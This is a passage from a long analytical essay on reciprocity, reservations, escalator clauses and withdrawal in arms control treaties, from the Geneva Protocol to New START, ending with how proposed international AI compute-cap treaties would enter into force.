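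That argument suits the United States better than most countries. It would not have helped Ethiopia in 1935, though neither would a right to retaliate in kind. States in between, which could make gas but could not expect to win a conventional air war, give up the most under a total ban, and some of them did not join.

### The germ weapons ban has no article on reservations

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germ weapons. None of its fifteen articles mentions reservations, so the general law of treaties applies, and some states made them. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, noted several in a 1997 table of the parties. Austria and Switzerland, for example, made reservations to protect their neutrality.

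The central article of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use. A British draft of 1969 had banned use, but the final text left that ban to the Geneva Protocol. On paper, a state could join the convention and keep its old right to retaliate with biological weapons, although it could not lawfully make or possess any.

According to the notice in the United Nations Treaty Series, Ireland withdrew its reservations to the Geneva Protocol on 10 February 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature two months later. When Ireland ratified the convention that autumn, it argued that a ban on possession could not coexist with a right to retaliate, and that keeping the old reservations could undermine the new treaty.

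The parties as a group took much longer to say so. Sims (2003), in *Towards the BTWC Sixth Review Conference*, traces their position through the convention's review conferences, held every few years. They addressed the reservations in 1991, and in 1996 they agreed more bluntly that reservations about retaliation, "even conditional, are totally incompatible with the absolute and universal prohibition" of germ weapons. But they could only call on states to withdraw the reservations, because a reservation to one treaty does not disappear when the state that made it joins another.

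### How the Chemical Weapons Convention closes the gap

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses three separate techniques, and each one blocks a different way back to retaliation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans use as well as possession, so a state with a forgotten stock of mustard gas may not use it. Its duties apply "never under any circumstances". Zanders contrasts this wording with the Geneva Protocol's "as between themselves", explaining that each party to the Convention commits itself separately and stays bound whatever another state does, whether or not that state has joined. This removes both the party-only condition and the release condition. It probably also rules out suspending the treaty under the general law when a rival cheats, because "any circumstances" would include a rival's violation.

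Article XXII then forbids reservations to the convention's articles. Without it, a government might have tried to restore the old condition when it ratified, and the other parties would have had to argue about whether this was compatible with the treaty's purpose. Governments can still make reservations to the annexes, which contain the detailed inspection rules and lists of chemicals, if those reservations are compatible with that purpose.

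By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that a party had declared, some 72,000 tonnes, which is impressive for a disarmament treaty. But parties can still keep weapons they don't declare, as Syria showed.

### The Senate objects to article XXII

The US Senate debated the convention in April 1997, days before it was due to enter into force. It objected to article XXII's ban on reservations on constitutional grounds. The Constitution gives the Senate the power to approve treaties, and senators had long used reservations to change the terms of their approval. If negotiators could ban reservations in advance, the Senate could only approve or reject a treaty as written.

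The Senate's first condition for approving the convention therefore required the President to inform all the other parties that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations "notwithstanding Article XXII". The Senate then attached none to the articles, so it preserved its claim to that right without testing whether the other parties would tolerate a breach of Article XXII.

Opponents of the convention had also proposed two conditions for joining. One would have delayed American ratification until Russia had ratified and taken other steps, and the other until a group of suspect states, including China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, had joined. They argued that the United States should not disarm while likely enemies stayed armed. Supporters answered that American law already required the destruction of most of the stock, so staying out would lose the country its say in the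 inspections without preserving a deterrent.

The Senate struck out both conditions and approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. China and the United States both ratified on 25 April, and Russia followed in November. Libya joined only in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. North Korea has never joined, so the second condition would have kept the United States out of the treaty to this day.

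Congress found other ways to adjust the terms. The Senate's conditions preserved the tear-gas exceptions of 1974 and barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. A 1998 law then let the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A treaty's ban on reservations can't prevent a party from writing such exceptions into its own statutes, and other parties may copy them. The President's power to refuse inspections fits badly with a treaty meant to make them hard to refuse. It is arguably worse than an open reservation, because other states could have formally objected to a reservation.

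### Mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Three later treaties ban reservations in almost the same words: the 1997 landmine treaty (article 19), the 2008 cluster-munition treaty (article 19) and the 2017 nuclear-ban treaty (article 16). All three also open with each party's promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids.

The case for an unconditional duty is partly different for landmines and cluster munitions. Gas in the two world wars mainly threatened soldiers, whose own army might retaliate. Landmines and unexploded bomblets keep killing farmers and children for decades after a war, and these people gain nothing if their army lays mines in return. The point about stocks also applies, since a mine in a warehouse can be used within hours.

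The governments behind the landmine treaty knew that refusing exceptions would keep some major military powers out. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and an easier way to withdraw in wartime, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign. China and Russia also stayed out, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban. Both treaties therefore impose strong duties but lack many of the most militarily important states, whereas the Geneva Protocol includes those states but imposes weaker duties.

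The negotiators of the cluster-munition treaty made a small concession in its text. Article 21 allows parties to fight alongside allies that still use the weapons, which NATO members wanted because the United States had not joined. The negotiators control the wording of a concession like this, and it applies to every party on the same terms, whereas each government would have written its own reservation.

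### What victims received in exchange

A country attacked with germs has little recourse. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Other parties must help it, but only after the Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. The convention has no inspectors, though the Secretary-General's investigation mechanism partly makes up for this and does not depend on the Council. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), shows that the office was still running courses for its roster of outside experts in mid-2026, including one on transporting toxic and infectious samples.

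The Chemical Weapons Convention offers much more. Its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects declared sites. Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. A party that suffers or fears an attack can ask for masks, detectors, antidotes and medical help. The OPCW's director-general must open an investigation within 24 hours of such a request and normally report within another 72.

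The parties can suspend a violator's rights in the organisation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and take the case to the United Nations. They first suspended a member's rights in April 2021, when Syria lost its vote, four years after the March 2017 attacks that led to the decision. A report circulated by the UN Security Council (2025) refers to that decision and to the continuing duty to report on whether Syria has put matters right.

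A soldier in a trench would not regard this system as a substitute for deterrence. A mask helps the same day, but the penalty depends on laboratories, committees and votes, and a government fighting for survival may not care about losing its vote in The Hague. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The system's main advantage is that a wrong accusation leads to an inspection, whereas under the old reservations it could have led to a mustard gas attack.

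### Chemical agents in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine, fought between two parties to the convention, has tested this exchange. Ukraine has accused Russian forces of thousands of chemical attacks, mostly with tear gas that drones drop into trenches and dugouts. The gas drives soldiers into the open, where artillery and other drones can kill them. The convention permits tear gas for policing but forbids it as a method of warfare.

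In May 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services reached the same conclusion in July 2025 and described Russia's use of chemicals as widespread. Russia denies the accusations and makes its own against Ukraine.

The OPCW's findings are narrower. Ukraine invited its experts, who published reports in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Samples from the front contained CS, the tear gas over which Britain and the UN General Assembly had disagreed half a century earlier. The experts had no mandate to determine who had used it. The reports establish that CS reached Ukrainian positions, but the case that Russia was responsible, and that chloropicrin was also used, rests on evidence from Ukraine and its allies.

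Ukraine did not claim a right to retaliate with gas. It asked for the OPCW's help, pressed for a fuller investigation and opened criminal cases. In December 2024 it charged General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical defence troops, with ordering the use of banned weapons. A bomb killed Kirillov in Moscow the next day, and Ukrainian security officials indicated that their service was responsible. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian troops and officials they held responsible for the use of chemical weapons. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a November 2023 election. By mid-2025 OPCW members had not suspended Russia's rights, although they had suspended Syria's.

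On one reading, this repeats the old pattern of using gas on an enemy that cannot reply in kind, and the convention plainly failed to deter it. But a right to retaliate would have done little for Ukraine, because using gas would have appalled the allies it depends on, and its enemy could have replied on a larger scale. The ban on stocks also did less than its drafters hoped, because CS and chloropicrin have everyday uses, so a state can obtain them without keeping anything that an inspector would call a stockpile. Burton raised the same difficulty about export bans in 1925.

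### Which Geneva reservations survive

Few governments followed Ireland quickly. Australia withdrew its reservations in 1986 and New Zealand in 1989. Withdrawals became more frequent in the 1990s, as the chemical treaty took shape. The Netherlands withdrew its reservations in 1995 and France, which had started the practice of making them, in 1996. Russia followed in 2001. Britain gave up the right to retaliate with germs in 1991 and with gas in 2002.

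Sims complained in 2003 that several states, including some major military powers, had still not withdrawn their reservations. Sims proposed that they finish by the convention's thirtieth anniversary in March 2005, but they missed that date. Sims thought that some reservations remained on purpose and others "simply by default", which seems right. Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands, for example, are both said to keep theirs, but they are unlikely to be planning gas warfare.

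NTI lists 23 states with reservations: Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Fiji, India, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, North Korea, South Korea, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Serbia, the Solomon Islands, Syria, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. Notices from France, the depositary, confirm that Cambodia, China, Israel and Nigeria made reservations, but they can't show that a reservation is still in force.

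The total would be 22 without Syria, whose statement the American list of the early 1990s classifies as a refusal to recognise Israel, with no claim to a right of retaliation. NTI's count has risen from 21 in its 2008 edition because it has since removed Portugal and added Cambodia, the Solomon Islands and Thailand. The three added states joined the Protocol between 1931 and 1983, and a state normally makes its reservations when it joins, so NTI was almost certainly correcting omissions.

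SIPRI accepts that a former colony could inherit Britain's or France's conditions, but only if it formally succeeded to the Protocol and became independent before Britain or France withdrew them. The American list shows seven former British colonies with inherited conditions. SIPRI doesn't count six of them as parties, because SIPRI requires a notice to the depositary or an uncontested declaration. The seventh, Eswatini (formerly Swaziland), acceded in its own right in 1991, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. On that evidence, the inherited conditions probably never had any legal effect.

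New members no longer attach conditions. The Dutch database shows that Honduras joined in June 2025 and Andorra in April 2026, both without reservations. They bring the total to 148 parties, up from the 146 that Zanders counted.

The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), resolution 79/48, calls on states that still have reservations to the Protocol to withdraw them. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 181 votes to none, with two abstentions. Twenty years earlier, a resolution with the same title passed by 179 votes to none, with five abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows UN disarmament votes. The 2024 resolution also asked the Secretary-General to report at the session that opened in September 2026. The Assembly has taken up the subject every two years since 2016, so another vote is due in that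 session.

At least eleven of the 23 states on NTI's list must have voted for the text, which called on them to withdraw their own reservations. The United Nations has 193 members, so ten did not vote, and eleven states on the list would remain even if those ten and both abstainers were all on it. Voting for such a text is easy for a government, whereas withdrawing a reservation may mean getting lawyers and generals to agree.

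### What a surviving reservation still does

A reservation to the Protocol removes only duties under the Protocol. If someone attacked American troops with gas, the American reservation would release the United States from the Protocol's ban on replying with gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid the reply. China and nearly all the other states on NTI's list are in the same position, because they belong to both later conventions.

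If such a state left the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would owe only the duties of the Protocol and customary law, and it could rely on its reservation again. A cautious defence ministry might keep a reservation for this reason alone. Keeping it takes little effort, but rivals can infer that the ministry has at least considered a time when the convention no longer binds the state.

For states outside the later conventions, the old rules still apply:

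| State | Germ weapons convention | Chemical weapons convention | On NTI's list | Could it answer gas with gas under these treaties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Party | Yes | No |
| China | Party | Party | Yes | No |
| North Korea | Party | Outside | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Outside | Signed only | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | Signed only | Outside | No | Perhaps, under the general law |

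Because Israel signed the chemical convention, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and using gas even in retaliation might do that. Customary law may also forbid retaliation by all five states, although a lawyer could argue otherwise because states as large as China, India and the United States keep their reservations.

A government can insist on reciprocity without writing a reservation. For decades, Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention as long as Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article XXII of the convention prevents Egypt from joining on that condition, so Egypt stays out. If Israel used gas first in a war between the two, Egypt could also invoke Israel's own release condition.

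## Withdrawal, suspension and escalator clauses

A government that has joined a treaty without a reciprocity reservation can still respond to a rival. Some treaties have an escalator clause, which lets a party exceed an agreed limit. Most modern arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. A government can also suspend its duties without leaving the treaty, although other parties may dispute its right to do so.

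### Escalator clauses in the naval treaties

In the 1930 London Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not these limits, so Britain could have been held to a fixed total while the nearby French and Italian fleets grew.

Article 21, reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, dealt with this problem. If new ships built by an outside power materially affected a party's security "in the opinion of that Party", the party could tell the others how much more tonnage it needed and why, then build it without waiting or getting their consent. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

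That last rule could spread a local rivalry to the other side of the world. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 150,000 tons of destroyers each, and Japan 105,500. If Britain had answered French building with another 30,000 tons, a fifth of its total, Japan could also have added a fifth, or 21,100 tons, although France was no threat to it. Britain invoked the article in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

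By then Japan had walked out of the next naval conference. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it in March 1936. This one limited the size of each ship instead of the total tonnage, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship, 23,000 for an aircraft carrier and 2,000 for a submarine. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* has several provisions for responding to other powers:

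- Battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches automatically if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which included Japan, had not accepted it by April 1937.
- Under article 25, the escalator clause, a party could exceed the size limits if an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them.
- Under article 26, a party could change its building programme for the year because of other threats to its security, but it still had to observe the size limits.
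- Under article 24, a party at war could suspend any of its duties by notifying the others.

The trigger in article 25 was more exact than the 1930 trigger, since it required an oversized ship rather than just an opinion about security. It also applied only to states outside the treaty, so if a party had built an oversized ship, the others would have had to rely on the general law on broken treaties.

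A party that wanted to use article 25 had to give notice of what it planned to build and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep any increase small. Three months after the first notice, each party could exceed the limits on battleships, carriers and submarines, unless they agreed otherwise. A single Japanese battleship could therefore end almost every size limit in the treaty if the consultations failed.

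### How the battleship limit rose in 1938

The limit on gun size was the first to be raised. Papers published by the US State Department show that in 1937 Britain planned to ask Japan to accept 14-inch guns and to avoid doing anything that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The naval historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, points out that the change came too late for the British ships of that year, because Britain had needed to order their guns by late 1936, before Japan gave its answer, and had ordered 14-inch ones.

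Early in 1938 the three treaty powers heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons. Time reported that they asked Japan whether this was true and that Japan replied eight days before their deadline but would not disclose its plans.

In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, sent in March, the American chargé in London described a last attempt to avoid escalation. The Japanese ambassador had asked what assurances would satisfy the three powers. British officials wanted Japan to state that it had built no ships over the limits, was building none and had no present intention of doing so. They also wanted to know its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and to be warned if its plans changed. They were willing to give Japan similar information in return. They expected little to come of the attempt, and it failed.

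The American government had a legal difficulty because it couldn't prove that an oversized ship existed. Hull (1938), the secretary of state, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one and that using article 25 was "open to serious objection". He relied instead on Japan's refusal to give information, which he thought affected American security. The refusal was a reasonable ground for worry, but it isn't the trigger in article 25, and a country that wasn't building oversized ships might also refuse to show its plans to three rivals.

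Hull's suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, which displaced well over 60,000 tons. Wright notes that Britain and the United States had expected the new Japanese ships to be at least 43,000 tons, so they had badly underestimated how far Japan would exceed the limit.

The United States gave formal notice around 1 April, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE*. France's diplomat in London had warned of "grave consequences" for France if others began building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and had asked Britain and the United States to leave most of the treaty unchanged. *NAVY STRENGTH*, a press report on Papers Past, said that France would not use the clause unless another European power broke the limit. It also reported that Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others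 did.

The consultations took the full three months. Hull had at first wanted no upper limit at all, and the American negotiators then asked for at least 45,000 tons. Britain preferred about 40,000, partly because its home dockyards could not take a ship wider than 110 feet. On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that this was the lowest figure they could agree on. He said that Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that other European powers would do the same (Hansard (1938)).

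Germany accepted the new limit in a separate protocol with Britain on the same day. The Soviet Union did so in early July, according to the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938). Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936 for the Limitation* (1938).

The three powers had raised one limit by 29 per cent and kept the rest, along with the duty to tell each other about new ships four months before starting them. This arrangement lasted only fourteen months, because Britain went to war in September 1939 and suspended the treaty. Escalation also did not restrain Japan, but it let the United States respond without ending the limits still in force between Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

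### The "extraordinary events" formula

Negotiators of nuclear treaties have usually preferred a right to withdraw. The partial test-ban treaty of 1963 set the pattern. According to SIPRI's summary, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The formula was a compromise over states outside the treaty. The United States wanted to be able to leave if China, which was about to become a nuclear power, began testing. An earlier Western draft had named nuclear tests by other states as a ground for leaving, but the Soviet Union objected. No party left when China tested a bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect.

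Later negotiators copied the formula into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and most American–Soviet arms agreements. Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that most treaties let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties often require one, but they generally let the departing state decide whether its reason is good enough.

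The formula therefore covers many more situations than a release condition or the law of material breach does. Aldova can leave if Brenland cheats, refuses to join, or joins and builds up some other weapon that the treaty permits. Brenland can dispute Aldova's reason but can't stop it from leaving.

### What Koremenos and Nau found about exit clauses

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined 142 treaties drawn at random from the United Nations' published collection. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of them had an exit clause. Human rights agreements nearly always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Under the general law, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

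The most common notice periods were twelve months and six months. Koremenos and Nau found longer ones in treaties with an "enforcement problem", where each party is tempted to break the rules while the others keep them. A long notice period gives the other parties time to prepare before the departing state is free of its obligations. Some treaties also have a waiting period, which bars parties from giving notice for a number of years after joining. These were longer in treaties with a "commitment problem", where a government wants to bind itself or its successors.

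The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which seems surprisingly short given how hard arms control is to enforce. The period is probably short because governments want to be able to leave quickly themselves, even though they also want a long warning before a rival leaves. If the rival is already cheating, a government that gives notice must keep complying alone until the period ends.

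Helfer cautions that most treaties in the sample have only two parties, and that exit clauses may be more common in treaties with more parties. The finding on notice periods also rests on only part of the sample. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, put the number at 86 treaties, 24 of them environmental. These were presumably the treaties with exit clauses, since 86 is about 60 per cent of 142.

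Peacock and colleagues tested a related idea on 619 environmental agreements. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. States were also more likely to sign if they had often accepted the same kind of clause before, so some treaty design that looks strategic may be habit.

Governments seem to withdraw from security treaties sparingly. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, counts more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and finds that states leave economic, labour and environmental agreements more often than security ones.

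### The American exit from the missile treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed almost 2,700 by 1991. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

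From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing, and later deploying, a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the treaty, and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire forbidden missiles. In December 2018 the US government gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its own duties, citing material breach, and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended the treaty in reply, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

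The other reason for the American withdrawal was China, which had never been a party to the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. The American commander in the Pacific told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he said it would develop such missiles unless both Russia and China agreed to stop.

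The formal case for withdrawal rested on Russia's violations, since China was not a party to the treaty. But China's missiles could still count as extraordinary events. The United States had set a precedent in 2002, when it left the 1972 treaty on missile defences citing threats from other countries and from terrorists, not a Russian violation.

The withdrawal allowed the United States to match China, but it also meant that Russia no longer had to pretend to comply. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy missiles of this range in any region until American ones appeared there. In August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by that promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

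An escalator clause might have let the United States deploy some missiles in Asia while keeping the ban in Europe. But the Soviet Union had agreed to a worldwide ban in 1987 partly because both sides could move the missiles easily, so a regional exception would have been hard to police. The clause also would not have addressed the complaint about Russia's missile.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave the landmine treaty

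The 1997 landmine treaty has a stricter exit clause. A departing state must explain its reasons in full and wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland followed in April. All five border Russia. They argued that the threat had grown since they joined and that their armies needed every means of defending a long frontier. Russia was using mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, but this did not violate the treaty because Russia had never accepted it. Russia was already outside the treaty when each of the five joined, but they had since come to think a Russian attack more likely.

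The three Baltic states left the anti-personnel mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). Finland gave notice in July and Poland in August, so Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. SIPRI's summary swaps the Finnish and Polish dates. Lithuania had also left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025, which SIPRI describes as the first withdrawal from any humanitarian arms control treaty.

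Finland and Poland regained the right to use mines when they left the treaty, but each had destroyed about a million of them under it and had to start buying or making them again. Aldova had the same problem with its gas, although a country can replace mines much faster than most advanced weapons.

The treaty remains in force for about 160 other states, and the exits gave none of them any right to use mines. It is weakest along Russia's border with NATO, where Norway is the only one of six alliance members that is still a party. The treaty has therefore lost nearly all the alliance members that seemed most likely to need it.

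### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because it was already at war. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under the exit clause the withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty.

Ukraine based its suspension of the treaty on a fundamental change of circumstances since it joined in 2005. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Ukraine could not plead a material breach by Russia because Russia was not a party.

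Several other parties objected that a state may not use suspension to reach a result that the exit clause forbids, and that a ban which applies "under any circumstances" is meant above all for wartime. The objectors have the better legal argument. A full-scale invasion is certainly a fundamental change, but the Vienna Convention also requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and the negotiators plainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule about it.

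On this argument, Finland, which was at peace, could free itself from the mine ban in six months, while Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, could not free itself at all. Governments that fear an attack therefore have a reason to leave early, before they know whether they will need to. In 1936 the naval powers instead let any party at war suspend its duties at once. That rule is better for a state under attack, but a mine ban that lapsed in wartime would protect hardly anyone.

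If the objectors are right, Ukraine is still bound, and any new use of mines is a violation. SIPRI lists Ukraine among the countries that allegedly used anti-personnel mines in 2025. Other governments have shown little willingness to punish Ukraine.

### Russia, New START and the limits after 2026

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for up to eighteen inspections a year, regular data exchanges and thousands of notifications. Either side could leave on three months' notice under the "extraordinary events" formula.

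On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them, and said that any future arrangement must account for British and French weapons. Older release conditions had also covered a rival's allies, but New START had no such term and no provision for suspension. The United States called the decision legally invalid.

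Russia gave no notice period, and it chose which duties to drop. It ended data exchanges and inspections, though inspections had already stopped during the pandemic. It said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers until the treaty expired. The United States also kept to the limits, but it responded by withholding its own data and most notifications. It described this as a lawful countermeasure that it would reverse if Russia returned to compliance.

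The numerical limits remained, but the means of checking them were lost. Satellite imagery gives a fairly good count of missile silos and submarines, but it doesn't show how many warheads each missile carries. In early 2025 the US government reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but could no longer send inspectors to find out.

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe its main limits for one more year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the nuclear balance. The offer had both a joining condition and a release condition, though it was not a treaty. The demand about the nuclear balance was vague enough to cover the planned American missile shield, which Putin mentioned. Trump said in October that the offer sounded like a good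 idea, but his government had not formally accepted it when the treaty expired.

On the day New START expired, Trump rejected an extension and called for experts to work on a new and better treaty. He had previously said that China should take part in future talks. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Continued restraint then depended on separate political choices by the two governments, and either could reverse its choice at any time.

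According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, the framework for controlling long-range nuclear weapons has collapsed. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia 1,796. These figures don't show that either country had broken the treaty's limit of 1,550, because SIPRI counts the weapons at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. China had about 620 warheads in all, of which SIPRI thinks 34 were deployed.

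### Whether the rest of the treaty survives

| Response | Trigger | Notice | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval escalator clause, 1938 | Suspected Japanese battleships | Three months | One limit rose and the others stayed |
| US exit from the missile treaty, 2019 | Russian violations, with China outside | Six months | The treaty ended |
| Five exits from the landmine treaty, 2025–26 | Threat from Russia, a non-party | Six months | It still binds some 160 states |
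| Russia's suspension of New START, 2023 | US aid to Ukraine and other complaints | None | Limits stayed until 2026, without inspections |
| Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty, 2025 | Russian invasion | None | It still binds the others, who dispute Ukraine's release |

The number of parties explains much of the difference. As Helfer notes, one side's exit ends a two-party treaty but usually leaves a larger one in force. The same seems true of international organisations. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* studied withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that losing a single member does not generally end an organisation.

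One state's exit can prompt others, so a treaty can lose its purpose while remaining legally in force. If Aldova leaves the gas treaty, a third neighbour that destroyed its gas because Aldova was doing the same will soon think about leaving too. The Baltic exits fit this pattern, since four governments announced theirs together and a fifth joined within weeks.

Of the three kinds of clause, the escalator clause kept the most treaty duties in force, because the United States could respond to Japan and still owe its other duties to Britain and France. It also forced the three powers to negotiate before any of them built a larger ship. But it suits only numerical limits. Negotiators can raise the limit on a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000, whereas raising the limit on gas or mines from zero would bring back the stockpiles that the later total bans abolished.

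Suspension can also preserve part of a treaty, and it is easier to reverse than withdrawal because the state doesn't have to ratify the treaty again. But the suspending state chooses which parts to keep. Russia kept the limits and dropped the inspections, so it could claim to observe the limits without inspectors testing the claim. A treaty could prevent this by allowing a party to suspend the limits but not the inspections. Rivals would then at least know how far that party had exceeded the limits.

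## AI duties that begin only if the United States and China join

Withdrawal and escalator clauses help a state that has already joined a treaty. No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train, so governments still have to decide which countries must join before such a limit takes effect. Under some treaties that researchers have drafted, any two countries could bring the limits into force by joining. Under others, the limits would wait until both the United States and China joined, so either could block them.

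### Who must join first in the proposed treaties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the loosest rule for entry into force. The treaty would cap the number of computing operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one system. Under article XIII, it would take effect 60 days after "the deposit of the second instrument of ratification", so any two states, such as Iceland and Malta, could bring it into force without the United States or China.

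But article II also bans the possession and use of systems above the cap, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of a later draft cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap. If Britain had ratified early, it would have had to stop its hospitals and ministries from using the best American and Chinese models, while their makers kept training new ones. The treaty also has less demanding duties, such as a hotline, protection for whistleblowers and rehearsed plans for halting a dangerous training run, but a state can't accept those without the cap.

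In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with the United States and China instead. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do it safely. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, but unlike Miotti's, it would let people keep using existing models.

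The draft refers to its entry into force, for example to set the date of a review conference, but none of the fifteen articles in MIRI's outline covers how it would happen. MIRI describes a deal between the United States and China that other nations join later. If those two negotiated it alone, the Vienna Convention's default rule would require both to consent before it took effect, so there would be a joining condition even without an article setting one. If Britain, Japan and the Netherlands also took part in the negotiations, the same rule would give each of them a veto, and a real treaty would need an article to prevent that.

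The United States and China would also run the agreement. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A British company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two powers could amend the agreement between themselves, while Britain could only recommend changes. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a fifteen-member council with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain would have had a permanent vote, and most decisions would have needed only a majority. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties must consent to changes.

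In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose what they call a conditional treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would have to let public AI safety institutes test their models, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. These duties would not depend on the United States and China joining, although Scholefield, Martin and Barten think the treaty would need both countries as parties to be effective.

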